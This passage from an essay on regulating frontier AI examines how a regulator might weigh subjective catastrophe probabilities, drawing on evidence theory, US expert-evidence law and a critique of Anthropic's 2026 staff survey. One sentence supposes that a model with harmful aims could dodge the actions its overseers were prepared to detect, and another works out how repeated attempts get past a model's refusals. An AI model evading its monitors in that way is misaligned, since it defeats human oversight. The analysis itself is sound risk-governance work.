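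The analyst could also discount each doctor's report before combining them. If each is 90% reliable, 10% of each report's mass moves to ignorance, and the Belief in a tumour falls from 1 to about 0.01. But someone has to choose the 90% figure. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts that discounting can help, but denies that it fixes the rule when strong conflict remains. It also points out that no theoretical method exists for deciding in advance how much conflict is too much.

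Ronald Yager's alternative counts contradictions as ignorance. For the two doctors, this leaves a mass of 0.0001 on a tumour and 0.9999 on ignorance. For the two witnesses, it gives 0.20 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum and 0.65 for ignorance, so a reader can see how little the testimony establishes. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) explains that Philippe Smets preferred to leave the contradictory mass where it was, without renormalising, because the list of possibilities might be incomplete. For example, the patient could have a fourth illness that neither doctor considered.

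In *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, Dezert, Tchamova and Han tested Dempster's rule with a circuit in which two branches powered three lights in proportion to the doctors' opinions, using 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.99 and 0.01. With both branches on, the lights for meningitis and concussion each received about 45% of the current and the light for a tumour about 10%. They conclude that Dempster's rule disagrees with nature. But currents in such a circuit add up, so the result was bound to be close to an average, and there is no reason to think that medical evidence combines in the same way.

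The example of the two doctors matters to a regulator because, under Dempster's rule, an expert who claims complete certainty overrides the other. If a developer's expert gives [0, 1, 0] and an outside expert gives [0.9, 0.05, 0.05], the combined result is [0, 1, 0]. Treating the developer's expert as 99% reliable would raise the combined Belief in catastrophe from 0 to about 8%.

The interpretation of experts' answers can matter as much as the rule for combining them. Lohn combines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% count as evidence against a catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of about 4%. If they represent ignorance, it gives a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. The rule also assumes that the experts have independent evidence. If both have only read the same test results, the second opinion adds no new evidence, so Lohn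 recommends a method that produces something like an average. Many experts on frontier AI rely on the same published tests, so a regulator would often need this method.

### A range instead of a point

Imprecise probabilities stay closer to ordinary probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a person's opinion as a committee whose members each have a precise probability. The lowest and highest of these are the person's lower and upper probabilities. If a ticket pays £1 when a theft occurs, an analyst who would buy it only below 5p and sell it only above 60p has a lower probability of 5% and an upper probability of 60% for the theft.

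The statistician Peter Walley thought that people with little evidence should have imprecise probabilities, which are ranges rather than single numbers, to reflect how little they know. He also wanted them to be able to suspend judgement. Someone with a wide range can decline both sides of a bet, whereas a precise probability always makes at least one side acceptable.

The philosopher James Joyce distinguishes the balance of evidence, meaning which way it points, from its weight, meaning how much there is. Someone might give a 50% chance of heads both to a coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and to a coin that nobody has tossed and that could be biased either way. Joyce would give 50% only to a coin known to be fair, and would use the whole range from 0 to 100% for the untossed coin.

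Defenders of precise probabilities reply that the difference between an untested coin and a well-tested one shows up in how much new evidence changes the estimate. Under one standard formula, a single head raises the probability of heads for the untested coin from 50% to 67%, but after 50 heads in 100 tosses, another head raises it only to 50.5%. A regulator could use this idea without adopting probability ranges, by asking a developer how much its estimate would change if the next test went badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this reply doesn't explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the well-tested coin.

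The width of a range also does not always show how much evidence there is. Two equally good witnesses who contradict each other can produce a wide range even though they have supplied plenty of evidence. A regulator would need to know whether a wide range came from a lack of evidence or from conflicting evidence.

Ranges also arise when an analyst knows the parts of a system but not how they are related. If two safeguards fail with probabilities p and q, the chance that both fail together lies between

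the larger of 0 and p + q − 1, and the smaller of p and q

If two safeguards each fail 1 time in 100, like the pump and its backup in the nuclear example, the probability that both fail is between 0 and 1 in 100. A developer that can't show that the failures are independent has evidence only for this range, not for the 1 in 10,000 that independence would imply.

### A range on both sides of the limit

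Suppose a regulator's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe and a developer reports a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. That range runs from 100 times below the limit to 100 times above it. It may faithfully reflect what the developer knows, but the regulator can't use it to decide whether to approve the model.

The regulator needs a further rule, and the choice of rule determines the result:

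| Rule | Value compared with 1 in 10,000 | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act on the worst value | 1 in 100 | Refuse |
| Act on the best value | 1 in a million | Approve |
| Take the ordinary average of the two ends | About 1 in 200 | Refuse |
| Take the geometric mean of the two ends | 1 in 10,000 | Exactly at the limit |

Philosophers have proposed less crude rules. Isaac Levi's rule allows any option that has the highest expected value under at least one probability in the range. Walley's rule excludes an option only if another has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. Here, approval is better at the bottom of the range and refusal at the top, so both rules allow either decision. Bradley discusses these rules in a thesis on scientific uncertainty and applies them to climate policy. He reaches largely negative conclusions and considers decisions under such severe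 uncertainty inevitably difficult.

Acting on the worst value is the most natural rule for a regulator whose job is to prevent catastrophes. A weighted average of the two ends would usually lead to the same decision here, because the regulator could approve the model only by putting about 99% of the weight on the bottom of the range. But acting on the worst value rewards overconfidence. A developer that claimed a range from 1 in a million to 1 in 20,000 would pass, while one that admitted to knowing less would fail. The regulator would therefore have to ask what evidence rules out values above the top of the range. Acting on Plausibility would create a similar problem, because it could be above the limit for almost any new model about which little is known.

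*Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) takes the opposite view from Walley and Joyce, and a pair of bets shows one difficulty with their view. One bet pays £3 if thieves steal a model this year and loses £2 if they don't. The other pays £3 if they don't and loses £2 if they do. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain £1. Suppose an analyst's probability for theft ranges from 10% to 90%, and the analyst judges each bet separately by its lowest expected value in that range. That value is a loss of £1.50 for each bet, so the analyst turns down both. The analyst could avoid this by judging the bets together. Similarly, a regulator who applies a cautious rule to each decision separately can get poor results, for example by refusing both a new model and the tests that would reduce the uncertainty about it.

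### Harms that nobody has listed

Triplets and ranges both require a defined event, but there may be catastrophes that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but never seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It calls for institutions to keep working to imagine catastrophes in the third group, because people tend to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

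Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on a US terrorism insurance programme. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses if a car bomb went off at a named street corner in Atlanta and the wind carried radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres. No such attack had happened. Under the proposal, an agency would write similarly detailed stories about AI, such as one in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and releases the agent on the New York subway. A separate group of experienced underwriters, the people who price risks for insurers, would then estimate each story's probability and the losses it would cause, also taking account of real events. The agency would combine their estimates, publish the story and the revised figures, and begin again with a new story.

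Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to keep a story from seeming more probable because it is vivid. The writers imagine what could go wrong, and the underwriters are free to decide that it almost certainly won't. A detailed story can also reveal a step at which someone could prevent the disaster, for instance by detecting a terrorist's questions to the model.

Carpenter and colleagues calculate the expected yearly loss from each kind of catastrophe as its yearly frequency times its average cost. Someone who doesn't engage in this exercise may still think of some of the possibilities, but will on average miss

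(1 − chance of thinking of it) × yearly frequency × average cost

If a catastrophe would happen once in 1,000 years and cost $500 billion, its expected cost is $500 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would miss $400 million of that on average. This calculation assumes that the underwriters' estimates are correct on average, although Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that estimated losses from an event that hasn't happened can't be checked against real ones. They also find that if underwriters are too anxious, a single inflated estimate is most likely to trigger an unwarranted ban in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

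The amount of detail is also a problem, because an attack at one particular street corner on one morning has almost no chance of happening, even if attacks of that kind are likely. The underwriters would need to estimate the risk of the whole class of similar events, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class. The agency would also have to make sure that its classes didn't overlap before adding up their risks.

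The procedure would give a regulator the systematic search for hazards that Feakins and colleagues found missing from frontier AI safety cases. A regulator could compare a developer's list of harms with the published stories and ask about any harms missing from the list. It couldn't use the list to calculate the total risk, because the estimate would leave out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have been through the exercise may underestimate this remaining risk. Criminals could also learn from the published stories, and a model with harmful aims could avoid the actions its overseers were prepared to detect. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

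## The case for admitting numbers that pass a reliability test

Underwriters who price imagined catastrophes and experts who answer with ranges or triplets both give subjective probabilities. A regulator who wants to use these answers has to decide which ones deserve attention. US federal judges regularly make similar decisions about expert witnesses. They don't require an expert to have a base rate, but they also don't let the jury hear an opinion just because the expert is well qualified. They ask how the expert reached the opinion and exclude it if the method is too weak.

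A regulator could do the same with safety cases, considering a developer's figure of 1 in 20,000 only if the method behind it met published conditions. The figure could still be wrong. Jurors can disbelieve an expert whom the judge has allowed to testify, and a regulator could likewise admit a number and then give it little weight.

### Birth defects, lung cancer and a worn tyre

For much of the twentieth century, many US courts admitted scientific evidence only if experts in the field generally accepted the method. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The families of two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. The families'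 eight experts concluded that it could cause them, based on animal and test-tube experiments, the drug's chemical structure and a reanalysis of the published data.

The Court told trial judges to examine the experts' methods for themselves. A judge should consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The Court called this inquiry flexible, so a method can do badly on one factor and still pass. But it said that expert knowledge must be more than "subjective belief or unsupported speculation". In context, the Court was objecting to beliefs without good grounds, which need not include subjective probabilities, and it accepted that science offers no certainties. When the case went back to the appeals court, the families lost again.

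In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court considered testimony from experts whose data were too far from their conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician, often had to put his hands and arms into transformer fluid, some of which contained PCBs, a group of hazardous chemicals. He developed lung cancer, and although he had smoked for about eight years, his experts testified that PCBs had contributed. They relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after researchers injected them with massive doses of PCBs. Joiner was an adult with a much smaller exposure and a different cancer. His experts also cited four studies of people. One found more lung cancer deaths than expected at an Italian factory, but the researchers saw no grounds for blaming PCBs. Another didn't mention PCBs.

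The U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the animal studies cited by Joiner's experts supported their opinions. Joiner had argued as if the issue were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion. The Court held that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and an opinion, and needn't admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the ipse dixit of the expert", meaning only because the expert says so. A regulator reviewing a safety case could likewise decide only whether the developer's evidence supports its number. It could do so without settling whether expert judgement can ever support a probability of catastrophe, a question on which Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics disagree.

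*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. A tyre had failed on a minivan, killing a passenger, and a tyre analyst blamed a defect. The analyst's method was to look for four signs that the tyre had been driven on with too little air, and infer a defect if fewer than two were present. The tyre was bald in places and had badly repaired punctures, and the analyst couldn't say whether it had travelled 10,000 miles or 50,000. The Court agreed that the trial judge could exclude the testimony. It said judges can use whichever *Daubert* factors suit the field, but an expert must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in professional practice. By that standard, a developer that runs thousands of tests before advertising that its model writes good code would find it hard to defend a catastrophe estimate from one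 meeting.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now requires that the expert's knowledge help the judge or jury, that the opinion rest on sufficient facts or data, that the methods be reliable, and that the expert have applied them reliably to the case. *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (Faegre Drinker, 2022) traces part of this wording to *Joiner*. Since December 2023, the rule has also required whoever offers the testimony to show that it more likely than not meets these conditions. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had been leaving the conditions for the jury to weigh instead of enforcing them.

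"More likely than not" here describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. A regulator could adopt that standard for admitting a number, but it couldn't approve a model just because a catastrophe was less likely than not.

### What the factors would require of a catastrophe estimate

A developer can meet the peer review factor without data on past catastrophes, but it would have to give outside experts its questions, the answers and the calculations, and let them publish their objections. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its February 2026 report, but METR wants future agreements to let developers redact only sensitive information, with no veto. A regulator could admit an estimate only if the developer had accepted those terms.

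Standards for carrying out the method don't need base rates either. Before anyone answers, a developer could publish a protocol setting out who will take part, exactly what it will ask, how it will combine the answers, and what it will do if someone misunderstands a question. Without a protocol, it could convene several panels and submit the lowest result. If a panel is as likely to come in below the regulator's limit as above it, a developer that convenes three has a 7 in 8 chance of getting at least one result below the limit. Other fields have such protocols. US nuclear regulators, for example, have had written guidelines since the 1990s for experts who estimate earthquake hazards. For frontier AI, Ziosi and colleagues found that researchers hadn't studied elicitation enough, so a regulator would have to draw up much of the protocol itself.

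Testing is harder. A developer can test whether its method is consistent by putting the same questions to two separate panels, or by planting errors, as Murray and colleagues did with their reviewer. But a method can be consistent and wrong, like a scale that always reads two kilos too low. The *Daubert* opinion distinguishes consistency from validity, which is whether a method shows what it is supposed to show, and requires scientific evidence to be valid. A developer can check the validity of some parts of its estimate, such as how often a filter misses dangerous requests or how long staff take to shut a model down, but it can't check the final probability this way.

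No developer can give a measured error rate for its catastrophe estimates, because no one knows the right answers. It could report how its experts did on questions that resolve within months, but a regulator would have to ask whether those questions were any more comparable to the catastrophe than the infant mice were to Joiner. Proposals for measuring error on rare events exist, and official reports on forensic science have since put great weight on measured error rates. *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), decided ten years before *Daubert*, shows what can happen when courts don't. The Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to predict in a death penalty case that the defendant would be violent again. One psychiatrist had put the chance at 100% without examining him. The American Psychiatric Association told the Court that such long-term predictions were wrong about two times out of three.

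General acceptance depends on whom the regulator asks. SaferAI's researchers think experts can estimate at least some AI risks usefully, while Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of extinction risk have no sound basis. A developer could claim acceptance by counting only people who already make such estimates. The Court addressed this problem in *Kumho Tire*, saying that general acceptance within a field doesn't help if the field itself is unreliable, as with astrology or necromancy. For now, a developer could probably show that experts accept fault trees and structured elicitation as general techniques, but not that they accept using them to calculate the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe.

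The most useful condition for a regulator may be *Joiner*'s limit on the gap between data and opinion, which isn't one of the *Daubert* factors. Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 9,990 of 10,000 requests for help with a weapon and concludes that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 20,000. The data support a refusal rate of 99.9%. They don't show how many criminals would try, how often each would try again, or whether the model's answers would work. If every attempt had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through, someone who tried 2,000 times would have about an 86% chance of getting through at least once. To meet the condition, the developer would have to write down each step between the refusal rate and the final number, with reasons, so that a critic could dispute it.

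A regulator that insisted on every factor would admit no catastrophe estimates, but waiving the error rate whenever it was unavailable would give up the factor that bears most directly on whether a number is right. A workable compromise is to require outside review, a protocol, consistency tests and a written argument from all developers, along with measured error rates for every part of the estimate that has data. Developers would then have to label the remaining parts as untested. The final figure would still contain guesses, but the regulator would know which parts were guesses and could try other values for them.

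### Estimates produced by language models

Some of the guesses may come from AI models, as they did when SaferAI had Claude play cybersecurity specialists. Under Rule 702, a judge would scrutinise an expert who relied on such guesses. It's less clear that the rule applies when someone submits them without an expert, or through a witness who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button".

The committee Furman chairs proposed Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the conditions of Rule 702 to the machine's output. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The comments were mixed. In May 2026 the committee revised the draft without advancing it and scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was necessary, according to LCJ's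 *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Even before that, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had reported that no version could take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The revised draft is still a useful guide for an AI regulator. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. In exceptional cases, other proof could be enough, such as convincing validation tests and studies showing a low error rate. Under the committee's note, judges should consider whether the system has been validated in circumstances like those of the case, whether people independent of its developer have evaluated it, and whether its output can be reproduced or audited. If nobody can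 explain how a system reached its answer, judges should usually exclude the answer unless an expert can show how the system was trained and that it seldom makes errors.

SaferAI's simulated specialists would have trouble meeting these conditions. The main check on them compared their opinions on ransomware with those of human experts, so it can't show which group was right. A human expert also looked for implausible values, which is more than just running the model but far less than explaining how Claude arrived at its answers. The exception for a low error rate isn't available for a catastrophe with no precedent. A developer that used its own model to estimate that model's risk couldn't claim that the estimate was independent.

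One advantage of simulated specialists over human panels is that a regulator can question them repeatedly. It could ask the same question 500 times in different words, or add a misleading number and see how much the answers change. Human experts would remember their earlier answers and might refuse to continue.

### Sixteen answers and a rating of "very low"

Anthropic's February 2026 rating of the risk from automated research shows how the conditions would apply to a real estimate. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, couldn't take over the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that the model couldn't automate research in AI or other important fields, and that the risk of a catastrophe by that route was very low.

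Anthropic's automated tests could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. According to Anthropic, the model came close to the maximum score on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. On another set it scored 0.613, just above the limit of 0.6 that Anthropic had set for ruling out equivalence. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

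The survey's central question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the 16 respondents chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

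The survey does badly on most of the conditions, usually for reasons that have nothing to do with base rates:

| Condition | The survey | Could Anthropic have met it without base rates? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | No reported check on whether staff answer such questions accurately | Partly, by comparing earlier surveys with what models later did |
| Peer review | METR saw the questions and summaries of the follow-ups | Yes |
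| Error rate | Unknown | Only for questions like the survey's own, not for catastrophe |
| Controlling standards | Leading wording, one-sided follow-up and a miscounted answer | Yes |
| General acceptance | METR recommended a different format and a larger sample | Probably, by using an established survey method |
| Gap between data and conclusion | "Under 50%" doesn't support "very low" | Yes, in part |

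The gap is the most serious failure, because someone who thought there was a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was 1 in 1,000. METR points out that the answers are consistent with any risk from 0 to 50%. It proposed adding the option "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage.

Even a unanimous answer of "under 1%" would not have been enough, because replacing a junior researcher isn't a catastrophe. To get from 1% to 1 in 20,000, Anthropic would also have to argue that a model with this ability would cause a catastrophe less than once in 200 times. If the answer were 50%, it would have to argue for less than once in 10,000. Anthropic says its staff have no consensus on a specific likelihood for this threat. It considers the worst outcomes "at least plausible" once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance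 research.

The argument could also fail even if everyone surveyed was right, because a model might speed up AI research dramatically without replacing every researcher. For example, it might do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. METR thinks this could lead to the same dangers. METR also wanted an explicit argument for Anthropic's assumption that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous kinds of research, such as weapons research. It thought the assumption was probably correct but hadn't examined it closely.

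The way Anthropic ran the survey could have lowered the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a higher level in its safety policy. The central question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so people who had misread the question and understated the model's abilities had no chance to correct their answers. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone to change an answer, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

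One of the five never answered the question directly. METR (2026) objected in its original review that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and one didn't answer directly. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

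Sixteen people is also a small sample, though METR treated this as a minor issue. If Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had said no, the 95% confidence limit would still have allowed for up to about 17% of its technical staff saying yes. Anthropic did try to get a range of views by including people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

Some evidence suggests that surveys like this one are error-prone. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. They took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, and judging one's own speed is different from forecasting what a model could do in three months. But METR cites this kind of experience as a reason to doubt that staff are well calibrated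 about AI's effect on their work. In Anthropic's survey, estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a key field of research. METR writes that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the original report's evidence alone. A court can similarly exclude an expert who turns out to be right, because the judge examines how the expert reached the opinion. The months of public use hadn't happened when Anthropic rated the risk in February, so a regulator deciding then whether to allow the model would have had only Anthropic's evidence and whatever tests outsiders had finished.

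A reliability test would have helped here, even though it couldn't have produced a correct probability. The regulator could have returned the survey with a list of faults, and Anthropic could have fixed most of them in a week or two by rewriting the questions, following up with everyone and asking more people. A regulator that required only a number might have accepted "under 50%", and one that rejected all numbers without base rates would have had no reason to ask for a better survey.

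### Exclusion of evidence about new risks

Applying the test strictly could leave a regulator with no evidence about new risks. This already worried some judges by the time of *Joiner*. Justice Stevens, who dissented in part, thought experts could reasonably reach a conclusion by weighing all the available studies together, even if no single study was enough. He noted that the Environmental Protection Agency assesses risks this way, although its threshold differs somewhat from a court's.

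The arithmetic supports him. Suppose four independent tests each give a result that is three times more probable if a model is harmless than if it is dangerous. Each result is weak evidence, and a regulator that examined them separately might exclude all four. Together they have a likelihood ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. The regulator should therefore apply the reliability test to the argument as a whole, while checking that the pieces of evidence are independent, which four versions of the same hacking test would not be.

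Exclusion also does more harm to the side that has to prove its case. In a lawsuit like Joiner's, that is the injured person, so the company usually wins if the expert is excluded. Under a notice system, critics of a release would be in a similar position. Critics outside the company will rarely have the developer's test results or access to its staff, and it would be unfair to reject their estimates for lacking data that only the developer holds. A regulator could avoid this by requiring the developer to supply the data, or by holding critics only to conditions that an outsider can meet.

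Judges also apply the test unevenly. Under *Joiner*, appeals courts can overturn a trial judge's decision only for an abuse of discretion, which covers clear mistakes but not reasonable disagreements. Two judges can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same method, and both rulings can stand on appeal. In a 2000 review of federal cases, Michael Risinger found that companies facing civil claims usually succeeded in excluding the other side's experts, whereas criminal defendants almost always failed to exclude the prosecution's. The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 was another attempt to make judges enforce the same conditions.

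An AI regulator would have a single staff and handle far fewer cases than the federal courts, so it could be more consistent. But it would deal with the same few developers repeatedly, and might become more lenient with those it knew well. If it published each decision to admit or exclude an estimate, with reasons, others could compare how it had treated different developers.

### What courts require of agencies

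Another objection to using the test for AI is that it comes from jury trials. Judges screen experts partly because jurors may not be able to tell good science from bad, but an agency can hire scientists. An agency can also ask for more tests and wait, while a judge has to rule on whatever the parties bring to trial. *Daubert* doesn't bind US agencies. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how they make decisions, lets them receive almost any evidence in formal hearings, as long as they have a policy of excluding what is irrelevant, immaterial or needlessly repetitive.

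Courts control agencies later, by reviewing their decisions. When an agency decides after a formal hearing, its findings need "substantial evidence", a low standard that requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept them. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert testified at a disability benefits hearing that the US economy had 240,000 jobs of one suitable type and 120,000 of another. The expert relied partly on private surveys and refused to show them, to protect clients' confidentiality. The Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that such a refusal doesn't automatically prevent testimony from counting as substantial evidence. A developer that kept its data secret could cite this case, although the Court said that a refusal could still make an expert less believable.

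For most other decisions, including most regulations, courts ask whether the agency was "arbitrary" or "capricious". *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) explains this test. The government had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, partly because it was uncertain how many people would leave the belts attached. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It may act under uncertainty, but it can't justify a decision just by reciting "substantial uncertainty". An agency that approved a model based on a rating like Anthropic's "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" would have to explain why the risk was acceptable despite the uncertainty.

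Courts give agencies the most freedom on questions that science can't yet answer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment, although no permanent store existed and the Commission acknowledged that the assumption was uncertain. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), saying that a court reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science must generally be "at its most deferential". *Loper Bright* (2024) ended judicial deference to agencies on the meaning of unclear laws, but it left this deference on factual questions in place.

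An agency that restricts an activity may have to show how large the risk is. In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes cancer, because the government hadn't shown that the limit addressed a significant risk. The lead opinion suggested that a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, while a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. It didn't require "anything approaching scientific certainty", and it allowed cautious assumptions if a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. A subjective estimate from a single AI researcher probably wouldn't meet that standard, but one that several independent groups had examined and defended might.

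Under these standards, a US agency could rely on a subjective probability of catastrophe that would fail several of the *Daubert* factors, if it explained why it did so. The explanation would have to connect the developer's evidence to the agency's decision, much as an expert is expected to connect data to an opinion under *Joiner*. If the agency had already made the developer write out each step of its argument and had recorded which steps it found convincing, it would have most of that explanation ready before anyone sued.

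## What the dispute over likelihood ratios in court shows

A regulator that relies on a developer's conclusion is acting on someone else's probability, even when the developer writes out every step of its argument. Jurors face the same difficulty with forensic experts, and lawyers and statisticians have argued about it since the 1960s. Most of the dispute is about whether an expert can work out a likelihood ratio and hand it to a juror, when the juror, not the expert, has to make the decision.

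### One chance in 12 million

In June 1964 someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and took her purse. Witnesses described a white woman with a blond ponytail, who left in a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and moustache. Police arrested Malcolm and Janet Collins. Brooks couldn't identify either of them, so the prosecutor called a college mathematics instructor, who explained that the probability of several independent events is the product of their separate probabilities. The prosecutor then supplied the probabilities himself:

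| Characteristic | Assumed frequency |
| --- | --- |
| Partly yellow car | 1 in 10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1 in 4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1 in 10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1 in 3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1 in 10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1 in 1,000 |

The product is 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor called the figures conservative and told the jury that the true chance was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants.

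California's Supreme Court reversed Malcolm Collins's conviction by 6 to 1. Justice Sullivan (1968), in *People v. Collins*, found no evidence for any of the six probabilities. The instructor had testified that he couldn't give a probability for a car being yellow. No one had shown that the characteristics were independent, either. If 1 man in 10 has a beard and 90% of bearded men also have moustaches, about 1 man in 11 has both, whereas the prosecutor's method gives 1 in 40.

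The argument would have failed even with better figures, because 1 in 12 million was the chance that a random couple would fit the description. The prosecutor presented it as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, a mistake now called the prosecutor's fallacy. An appendix to the opinion shows how much the two can differ. Suppose 12 million couples could have been in the area. On average one of them fits, but there is about a 37% chance that none does, a 37% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do. The witnesses saw one such couple, which rules out the first case, so the chance that there was at least one other is 26 ÷ 63, or roughly 40%.

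The calculation also left out the possibility that a witness was mistaken or that the driver wore a false beard. Sullivan thought few jurors could resist giving too much weight to a number that ignored these possibilities, though the court had no general objection to mathematics in trials.

### A chart for jurors

In 1970 Michael Finkelstein and William Fairley proposed a way to use such statistics properly. An expert would tell the jury how common a piece of evidence was and show them a chart listing the posterior for each of a range of priors. Each juror would choose a prior based on the rest of the evidence. Suppose a palm print on a murder weapon matches the defendant's and would match 1 person in 1,000. A juror who thought the defendant 1% likely to be guilty would move to 91%, and one who started at 25% would move to 99.7%.

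Laurence Tribe replied in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). The chart assumes that the print would match an innocent defendant only 1 time in 1,000, which leaves out the possibility that someone planted it. If there is a 1% chance that an innocent defendant was framed, the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 91. Tribe worried that jurors would focus on the numerical match frequency and neglect the unquantified possibility of a frame-up. He also thought it wrong to ask jurors for a probability of guilt when they are supposed to presume innocence, or to make them state what risk of convicting an innocent person they would accept.

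The moral objection carries little weight for an AI regulator. A model has no right to the presumption of innocence, and regulators in other industries openly set acceptable levels of risk. The objection about neglected possibilities matters just as much outside a courtroom, because a developer is likely to leave out of its figure whatever was hardest to quantify, such as the chance that its testers made a mistake.

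### A shoe print in England

An English jury convicted a man, known in the law reports as T, of murder partly because marks at the scene resembled the soles of his Nike trainers. *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011) explains how an expert from the Forensic Science Service assessed the match. If T's shoes made the marks, the sole pattern was certain to match. If other shoes made them, the expert put the chance of a match at 20%, because 20% of the shoes the service had recently examined had that pattern. The likelihood ratio for the pattern was therefore 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. The expert assumed that half of the relevant shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. Size and damage together gave a ratio of about 10, and multiplying the three ratios gave about 100.

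The jury never saw this calculation. The expert reported "a moderate degree of scientific support", the service's wording for ratios between 10 and 100.

Under cross-examination, the expert gave different figures. Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole over roughly ten years, and 3% of them were T's size. Shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in the last seven years. The periods don't match, but these figures suggest that very roughly 1 pair in 12,700 had the right sole and size. The expert had calculated a likelihood ratio of only about 50 for pattern, size and damage together. The results differ because the expert's calculation used shoes examined in a crime laboratory as the reference class, while the sales figures cover shoes sold to everyone.

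The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal in 2010. It said the expert was wrong in principle to leave out how he had reached his conclusion. It also held that the data couldn't support the calculation, since the service's database held 8,122 shoes, while people in Britain buy about 42 million a year. The court said experts shouldn't use likelihood ratios outside DNA and possibly other fields with a "firm statistical base".

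The court still let shoe experts say that a shoe "could have made" a mark, and sometimes give a stronger opinion based on experience. According to the case summary *T, Regina v*, an expert who gave a stronger opinion had to label it as subjective and avoid words like "scientific". *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) describes a 2011 ruling, *R v South*, that lets an expert give the verbal equivalent of an uncertain ratio on the same condition. An equivalent rule for AI would let a developer describe a probability as "very low" but not as "1 in 20,000".

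### Objections to the ruling

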